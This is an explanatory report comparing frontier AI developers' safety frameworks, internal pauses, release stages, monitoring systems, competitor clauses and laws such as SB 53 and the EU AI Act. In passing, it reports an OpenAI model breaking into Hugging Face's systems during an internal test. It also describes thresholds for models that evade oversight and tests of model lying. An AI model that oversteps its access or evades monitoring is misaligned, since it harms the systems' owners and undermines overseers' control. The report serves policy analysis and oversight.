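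In August OpenAI said that after a top-priority alert, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, as it seems it should have, OpenAI missed its target by about two hours. It has since built a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to decide to give the order.

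On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

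Under version 2, a High model needs good security during development, but OpenAI doesn't have to argue that the next stage of training is safe. With a safety case, OpenAI would have to make that argument before the model acquired new abilities. OpenAI admits that this is harder than in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability makes AI more complex in ways nobody can fully predict. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the guidelines describe a goal more than a standard it already meets.

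### From research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now handles a model from training to release. 日本時事新聞 explains that a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It says alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) cannot yet prevent harm on its own at this stage. Research models have often not finished their safety training, and they can act on a very large scale without a person checking each step. OpenAI gives the example of the 10,000 agents it used on the Navier–Stokes problem.

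The second stage is internal use, in which employees try the model on real work. The model can now reach the internet, internal messages, and OpenAI's source code, which the company calls a major change in the level of danger. After testing how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, the company relies more on alignment, but monitors still check everything the model does.

The public gets access in the third stage, when OpenAI also has to guard against users who want to cause harm. It runs more safety tests, publishes the results and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. After release, it looks for dangerous use across many accounts, which can reveal patterns that a single conversation would not.

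Having employees use a model first is a more careful form of iterative deployment, since they now find problems before customers do. But it is not necessarily the safest way to start, because a model that misbehaves inside OpenAI could interfere with the code and systems the company uses to build and monitor later models. A customer's chatbot normally cannot reach those systems.

### Whether OpenAI has published the rewritten framework

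In its August post on pacing, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover both training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) called this a rewrite, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted its rulebook was outdated. OpenAI's own wording was milder, saying it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework.

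OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. In late September, it was still working on a framework to codify its safety-case practices. The newest entry on its *Safety* news page in mid-November was about Control Room. Version 2 therefore seems to remain in force nineteen months after publication, although OpenAI said it would review the document at least once a year.

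The delay matters because most of the new protections appear only in blog posts. The August monitoring requirements and the November reviews between stages may be stricter than anything in version 2. But OpenAI could relax practices described only in blog posts without amending its framework, and outsiders might not notice.

### The disputed preparedness team

It is also unclear who carries out the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. Both accounts could be partly right if the company moved some of the staff or duties but kept a team under the same name.

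Version 2 gives formal powers to the advisory group, the leadership and the board, so disbanding the team would not in itself violate the framework. It could still weaken the process, because the advisory group depends on other people to run the tests and write the reports it reviews. The assessment of Astra in August suggests that OpenAI still had people doing this work, but it doesn't show whether they had as much independence or time as before.

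On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The programme's rules cover conflicts of interest, discussions with employees, disputes and publication. In Version 2, OpenAI had promised outside evaluation only where it thought this was warranted and "when available and feasible". The new programme is a pilot that may soon give outsiders more information, but its value will depend on what the assessors can see and how freely they can publish criticism.

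### Proposals to slow the whole field

In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI also raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems that can improve themselves, to allow more time to study them. It described safety research as a way to help the world make that decision.

OpenAI was more definite in a policy statement on 9 September 2026. It said it would work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards, "with or without government support", and campaign for compatible international rules on measuring abilities, keeping humans in control, and deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". The statement quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence, including the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

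These proposals leave open the hardest question, which is what ability or rate of progress should cause everyone to slow down. Version 2 already requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical threshold for self-improvement unless it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could propose the same rule for the industry, although a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months would be a very late warning.

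Joint rules would also put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than pausing alone, since its rivals would have to stop too. That is a reason to doubt how much the company would give up without them, but OpenAI did pause part of its frontier training twice in 2026, for about 25 days in total, without waiting for anyone else. Both pauses followed failures in its own systems, though, and neither tested whether OpenAI would stop because a model was improving too fast.

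## The stated strategies of Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind is unusually explicit about the forecast behind its safety plans. In April 2025, a large group of its researchers, including Shane Legg, published "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security". The paper covers AI up to the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and the researchers consider it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030. The paper focuses mainly on misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes.

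The researchers expect frontier AI to keep coming from the current paradigm, meaning neural networks that improve with more compute, more data and better algorithms. This is close to the broad reading of "scaling alone". The expectation lets Google concentrate on safeguards that fit the way it already trains models, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring its written reasoning. If developers moved to a different kind of system, Google might have to replace those safeguards. Continual learning would pose a milder version of this problem, because a model that updated itself every night could soon differ from the one Google had tested.

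The paper also assumes that AI will keep improving after it matches the best people. Since a person can't reliably judge work they don't understand, Google wants to develop amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people check other AI systems. In a debate, for example, one copy of a model argues for an answer and another looks for flaws. A judge who could not have found the mistake in a 10,000-line program may be able to confirm it once the second copy points to the right line. If AI did stop at human level, some of Google's work would have been unnecessary, but it would not have increased the danger to anyone.

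Being wrong about continuity would be much worse. The paper assumes that general ability won't make large jumps while compute and research effort rise gradually. If that holds, Google has a chance to find each new problem while it is still small. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, because AI that speeds up research could compress years of steady improvement into months.

Continuous progress is plausible for general ability but less so for single skills. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, OpenAI's score rose by about 55 points from one model to the next. Many dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network, are also fairly specific, so a developer could see smooth progress overall and still miss a jump in one of them.

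The plan has a second line of defence in case a model turns out to be misaligned. Google would limit the model's access and monitor its actions, as it would with an employee it can't fully trust.

### Capability levels and early warnings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) turns part of this plan into company rules and refers to the 2025 paper for examples of safeguards. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, appears to still be in force. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The new version adds Tracked Capability Levels for "significant" but not severe harm.

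| Area | Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Tracked | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None specified |
| The same weapons | Critical | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Critical | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
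| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | Systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Knows enough about its situation, and evades basic oversight well enough, that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | None specified |
| Acceleration of AI research | Critical | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
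| Automation of AI research | Critical | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow RAND's scale, except for level 2+, which Google created by adding measures to level 2 against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It runs early-warning evaluations, which test the model on specific threats, and tries to give the model the tools and inference compute that a capable user might add later. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. A model that crosses the threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so Google studies it more closely and writes a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but if Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may change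 the alert threshold instead.

Google fully assesses a later version of the same model only if it has improved enough to undermine the reasons for accepting the earlier version. Google may also skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

For AI research, Google may also use evidence about its own progress. This is reasonable, since no outsider is likely to try harder than Google to speed up Google's research. But as the acceleration level is worded, a model reaches it only after people have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially, so an early warning depends on the model reaching the alert threshold first.

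### Where Google requires safeguards

When a model reaches a critical level, Google must add a safety case to its assessment of the remaining risk. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explain that Google used to review safety cases only before external launches. Google now also reviews them before large internal deployments of models that reach the critical levels for advanced AI research, because a model that helps to build other models can do damage even if it is never released to customers.

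Whether Google requires deployment safeguards, such as refusal training and monitoring, depends on the type of risk and on who will use the model:

| Level reached | Further development | Internal use | External release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any misuse level | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Not required | Required for high-risk uses | Required |
| Either AI research level | Not required | Required for high-risk uses | Required |

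High-risk internal uses include building Google's security systems and automating AI research. At the stealth level, Google can also accept the risk without further safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

Google could therefore keep training a model that had reached the critical level for biological weapons, and let its employees use it, without any of these safeguards. Google argues that background checks and limits on access are enough to deal with insider misuse. That is fairly convincing for biological weapons, which need a malicious person to build them, but less so for hacking, where the model itself may be the attacker. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so during an internal test. Google's critical level for cyber would not by itself have required deployment safeguards for such a test, though its level for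 stealth might have.

The framework adds that Google applies safeguards throughout a model's life where appropriate, so safeguards that are "not required" may still be in place, though Google could leave them out without breaking the rules.

Security rules, which protect the weights from theft or tampering, apply during further development. Google can satisfy them by reaching the recommended security level, judging that its existing security is adequate, or deciding that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. A model that met none of these conditions would fail Google's test for further development. The text implies but does not state that Google would then have to stop development or improve its security.

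### How other companies' models enter the judgement

Like OpenAI, Google can consider rivals' public models when it assesses misuse risk, and may conclude that releasing its own model adds little to the danger those models already pose. It can also count its security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

This reasoning works for one company at a time but not for the industry as a whole. Suppose five developers each have a weakly safeguarded model that can help someone make a pathogen. Each can truthfully say its release adds little to the danger from the other four, even though the danger would fall a great deal if all five improved their safeguards. Google recognises part of the problem. It says its precautions will protect society effectively only if other developers use similar ones, and that the whole field must adopt level 4 security for models able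 to automate AI research.

Rivals' models matter less at the AI research levels, where they can justify weaker security but aren't among the framework's listed reasons for accepting weaker deployment safeguards. This makes sense, because a rival's careless release doesn't reduce the danger from a misaligned model working inside Google.

### An outside assessment and the levels reached so far

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a GovAI staff member writing in a personal capacity, calls the new version a meaningful improvement. It welcomes the tracked levels because they prompt action before the risk becomes severe, but it finds the governance section thin. Google says it has assigned responsibilities and has procedures for escalating concerns, but it doesn't say who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. The framework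 also leaves the role of outside experts vague and doesn't explain the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm.

The assessment slightly overstates Google's position on security by describing it as a commitment to a higher standard. Google only recommends level 2+, and its rules for accepting risk allow weaker security than that.

Google's record on publishing its results is mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which summarises a model's abilities and safety tests, despite promising at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to disclose such information. Google said the card was coming. After the public had begun using the model, Google reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level.

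The company was more careful with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026 it gave only a limited group access to the model, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes independent tests for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, which is more than the framework requires.

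The report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. Based on that finding, Argon has reached neither of the critical levels for AI research. Anthropic declared its own research threshold met about a month later, but acceleration that the company expects also counts toward that threshold.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

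Publishing a model's weights makes most deployment safeguards much weaker. Once people can download the model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or cut off their access, and a skilled user can train away its refusals. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to consider what the model could do with its safeguards removed.

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in 2025. The thresholds below come from those versions.

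| Developer | Main areas covered | Example of a threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk enough | Stop development |
| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | High or critical risk | Add safeguards, or pause if they aren't enough |
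| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Lets a non-expert reliably produce and use such a weapon | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions | No deployment until the rate is lower |

Meta's Frontier AI Framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the abilities that would make them possible. If a model would give significant help towards such an outcome without fully enabling it, Meta rates it "high" risk and won't release it until it has reduced the risk. The strictest rule applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable the outcome, so it might not apply if a criminal could get the same help from another company's model. Amazon's thresholds similarly count only help beyond what other public tools and research provide.

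Meta used to be the best-known American advocate of open weights, but in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The company has since published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares that report with other developers' safety documents and argues that readers should be able to trace the steps from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. This is a good test for Meta in particular, because its framework relies more on judgements about whole scenarios than on scores.

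Microsoft first screens its models with general benchmarks and studies the strongest ones more closely. Its promise to pause covers development as well as deployment, so as written it goes further than Google's rules. But Microsoft's executives or their delegates decide whether a risk is too large. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, as head of Microsoft AI, also set out a broader aim, "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that work within set limits and stay under human control.

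xAI's limits are the easiest to check because they are numbers. In August 2025, the company said it would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, for example about making biological weapons. For loss of control, it required the model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A model that lied 45% of the time would pass, which is a remarkably weak standard. It is also hard to see how a test of honesty alone could show that people would be able to stop a model from taking harmful actions.

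The refusal limit has a different weakness, which is that it measures how a model behaves with its safeguards on. It is therefore a poor guide to the model's behavior once people can download its weights. This matters for xAI because it has published the weights of some older Grok models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) partly addresses the problem by also assessing the model's underlying abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, in line with what is now called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework.

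### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with "one goal and one product". They planned to sell nothing before building a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure wouldn't distort the work. They would increase the system's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The company has raised billions of dollars on this plan.

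A company that releases no models before its final one doesn't have to rush to match a rival's launch, but it gives up most of what developers learn from users. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether its safety work is ahead of its capabilities, because they have no model to test. A framework like Google's would restrict such a company little before its final launch, because most of Google's requirements begin with external release.

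In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that going straight to superintelligence was still the company's default plan, but that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually and in advance. He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take longer than expected and because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they can see it. He added that even under the original plan, the final release would be gradual.

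### Chinese developers

Chinese developers have published much less about catastrophic risk, though they face more government checks before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes rules in force since August 2023. Companies must register public AI services that could influence opinion and pass a security assessment before releasing them. The assessment covers matters such as discrimination, reliability and "core socialist values". A technical standard from 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, but it concentrates on content, rights and the reliability of the service, so a model with dangerous capabilities in biology could still pass.

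In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, voluntarily pledged to test their models before release and throughout their use. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, neither version sets a level of ability at which a developer must stop or add particular safeguards.

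The nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western risk framework in July 2025. It has yellow lines, which call for more protection and oversight, and red lines, which can lead to limits on further development or release. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and recommends using scaling laws to predict a model's abilities before training begins. Its developers offered it as a template for companies, so it doesn't commit DeepSeek or Moonshot to anything.

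DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking, but it hasn't published the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found no published biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1 model. Private tests can still help a company make decisions, but outsiders can't use unpublished results to judge a model that anyone can download.

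The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot made the weights public less than two weeks after the model's release.

Removing the material suits open-weight models better than training them to refuse, because users have less dangerous knowledge to unlock. But the effect was modest. The previous model scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by only about a sixth. Much of the remaining skill presumably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the product. Anyone with the weights and enough compute could also train the model on the missing material.

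### Developers without a published framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. Besides the large American companies, they include Nvidia, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. Safe Superintelligence, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Mistral are not on the list, though Zhipu and Mistral both promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a framework. METR compiled the list before Google released version 3.1 of its framework, so some of the missing companies may have published policies since.

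## How the strategies differ and what binds developers to them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have rules for AI that could take over AI research, but the rules differ on who decides and what has to stop. The table below uses the documents in force in early December 2026: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1. The first row gives only the thresholds for AI research.

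| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | AI could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles (or soon will), plausibly because of automation | High: AI helps like a mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: AI fully automates research, or speeds up progress fivefold for months | AI has made progress substantially faster, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI at about the same cost |
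| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust | The chief executive or a delegate, on advice from a staff committee; the board can reverse the decision | The framework doesn't say |
| What must stop? | Nothing automatically; two competitor clauses can require a delay | At High, release without sufficient safeguards. At Critical, further development, until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Release and high-risk internal use without safeguards; development only if security is inadequate |
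| What changes if a rival is ahead? | The leader's duty to delay no longer applies | Nothing, unless the rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Google may accept weaker security if it matches what others use |
| Who outside can check? | Reviewers approved by the Trust, if a model is past the threshold and the public report is heavily redacted | Outside testers, where OpenAI thinks this is warranted and feasible | The role of outside experts is vague |

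OpenAI has the firmest rule about stopping, and Anthropic has the firmest rules about outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a roughly annual third-party review and lets staff report breaches anonymously. The review will cover whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

METR found in December 2025 that eight of twelve published policies set conditions for halting development. It counted Anthropic's policy among the eight because of a rule that Anthropic dropped two months later.

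### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a developer is partway through training a model that seems able to do most AI research. The evidence is uncertain, and the developer thinks a rival is two months ahead.

Anthropic's policy would probably not require it to stop. A model that can do most research doesn't meet the test of replacing all research staff, though the company might still expect progress to double. In November, Anthropic declared its research threshold met based on its overall progress, so its security and logging plans should already apply. The duty to delay, which falls on the leader, would not apply because a rival is ahead.

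Anthropic would have to delay only if it had strong evidence that every competitor at this level could show its models were safe, and Anthropic's own precautions were worse. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether this is so. A careful, open rival could therefore oblige Anthropic to wait. If a rival were secretive, Anthropic would be free to continue, though it could still choose to pause.

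The public might not hear about the model for some time. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it uses a model internally and decides that the model poses significantly greater research risks than those already analysed in public. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high, and cites the danger rivals already pose as part of its reason for going ahead, its next Risk Report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to warn the public.

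Under OpenAI's framework, the result depends on whether automating "most" research counts as reaching the Critical threshold. Such a model is well past the High threshold, which requires strong security but lets training continue. If OpenAI decided that the model had reached Critical, the company would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The rival's two-month lead would not change this, because OpenAI can lower its requirements only after another developer has released a dangerous system. OpenAI's September guidelines would also call for a safety case before reinforcement learning continued, but they are not yet part of the framework.

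Google might not have to assess the model yet, since its framework schedules the main assessment before the first external release. If early tests crossed the alert threshold, Google would study the model more closely and write a response plan. If the model reached a critical level, Google would need safeguards before using it to automate AI research, but not before training it further. Google would also need adequate security, and could cite the rival's security to argue that its own was adequate.

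Only OpenAI's text could clearly require a halt in this case, and only if OpenAI itself judged the model Critical. At all three companies, employees interpret the uncertain evidence, and their employer would fall behind its competitors by stopping.

### The problem behind competitor clauses

A collective-action problem arises when each party gains by acting selfishly but all would do better if everyone cooperated. Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to wait for better safeguards or race ahead. Each outcome below has two invented scores, A's first and then B's, that combine profit and safety.

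| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both waited.

Promises don't solve this problem, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise. A penalty of 2 for racing would solve it. Racing would then be worth 2 against a developer that waits and −1 against one that races, so waiting would be better in both cases. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly proposes combining collective action among developers with government measures that "shift incentives".

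If the developers fear a catastrophe enough, however, each would prefer to wait as long as the other did. Suppose racing against a developer that waits is worth only 2, because dangerous AI could also ruin the company that built it. If A thinks B will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Waiting is better if p is above one half. An inspector who could raise A's confidence that B will wait from 40% to 70% would change A's decision without any fine.

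Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors makes sense in this second situation, as long as it can find out what they are doing. OpenAI now wants joint rules, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet said where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check.

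### Whether one company's restraint matters

Anthropic's argument that a lone pause lets the least careful developers set the pace is most convincing when the leader's advantage is small. If a company two months ahead pauses for six months, it delays the frontier by only two months, because a rival then takes the lead. A pause by a company that is already behind doesn't delay the frontier at all.

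Even a company that is behind can reduce the risk from its own models. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 7.8%, a reduction of almost a fifth. Restraint would be futile only if the other four became more dangerous as a result, for instance by hiring the company's researchers and racing harder.

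Restraint can also influence other companies and governments. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Under the EU's code of practice, a company that signs may continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, which is much like the rule Anthropic gave up.

This works best for practices that outsiders can see and competitors can adopt without much sacrifice, such as publishing a framework or giving evaluators access. Long pauses require far more sacrifice. Lotz reports that Amodei called even Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", and rivals may admire such a delay without copying it.

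Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic could promote better safety practices from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can influence others without leading, though less powerfully. The hope of setting norms therefore supports restraint more than it supports staying in the lead.

### Laws and voluntary agreements

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

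| Instrument | Who it covers | What they must disclose | Maximum penalty | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies that signed | A safety framework | None | Twelve had published one by December 2025 |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A framework, a report on each new frontier model, and serious incidents (to the state, within 15 days) | $1 million per violation | No known fines |
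| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, much as in California | A framework, and serious incidents (to the state, within 72 hours) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally above 10²⁵ FLOP | A framework, model reports and serious incidents, mainly to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Power to fine since August 2026; no known fines |
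| US pre-release access, June 2026 | Developers that agree to take part | Access to top models up to 30 days before release | None in the executive order | See below |

The strongest promise is in the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic signed, but its current policy no longer commits it unconditionally to stopping. That is hard to reconcile with the promise, though nobody can penalise the company for it.

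SB 53 goes further by making a company's own framework enforceable. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may encourage vague frameworks, since a company can't easily break a promise to do what it considers appropriate.

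An early dispute shows how hard enforcement could be. In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

Companies can also separate their legal promises from their stricter ones, so a company might break its best-known safety promise without breaking the law. OpenAI's rule on halting development isn't in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators. Anthropic likewise says it deals with SB 53's requirements in separate documents.

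The fines differ greatly in size. Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion in September, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. At that revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be almost $2 billion.

According to METR's excerpts, the EU's code also requires a developer to define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. GPT-6 Astra appears to have reached the top cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so OpenAI seems to need a higher tier to comply, unless it has already added one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but has to show in some other way that it does.

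The strongest known government action against a frontier model came from outside these frameworks. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order on pre-release access describes a voluntary scheme and states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the scheme, so outsiders can't tell what developers must do to pass.

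The White House has also asked companies to police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It calls for four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
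- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

A company that did all this would have more independent oversight than Google's published framework describes. But the accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

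The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed it. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the largest developers, so the agreement gives a company little assurance that its rivals will wait.

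Amodei now wants a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development. He would let states go further in most areas, and would not let a company escape liability for harm by complying with the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

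### How outsiders score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median | Best practice from all twelve combined |
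|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, such as safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies that measure their risk against competitors could end up lowering standards together.

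These scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they did or how well their safeguards worked. Choosing the criteria and assigning the scores also involves judgement, and a young industry was likely to do badly by the standards of nuclear power. The study predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% doesn't describe the policy in force.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers conduct as well as documents. Independent experts grade companies in six areas, including current harms, governance and existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. None scored above a D for existential safety. Letter grades also hide a lot of judgement, and the institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence. But both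 the index and the assessment by Stelling and colleagues put Anthropic first, with a score well short of good.

### Whether forecasts explain the differences

How OpenAI and Google expect AI to progress explains part of their general approach. OpenAI's gradual releases and Google's early warnings both rely on AI improving without a sudden leap.

Changing forecasts have also changed some plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down, one of which was that progress had been much faster since about the summer. Expectations about superintelligence helped make Zuckerberg more cautious about open weights and Sutskever more willing to release AI early.

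Developers' forecasts explain much less about their rules on stopping. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all given dates within a few years, yet their companies have quite different rules on stopping. None of Anthropic's three main reasons for dropping its rule was a change in its view of scaling.

The same forecast can also support opposite policies. Amodei treats rapid progress as a reason to slow down, but a company that expects a rival to reach human-level AI within months may see it as a reason not to be the first to stop.
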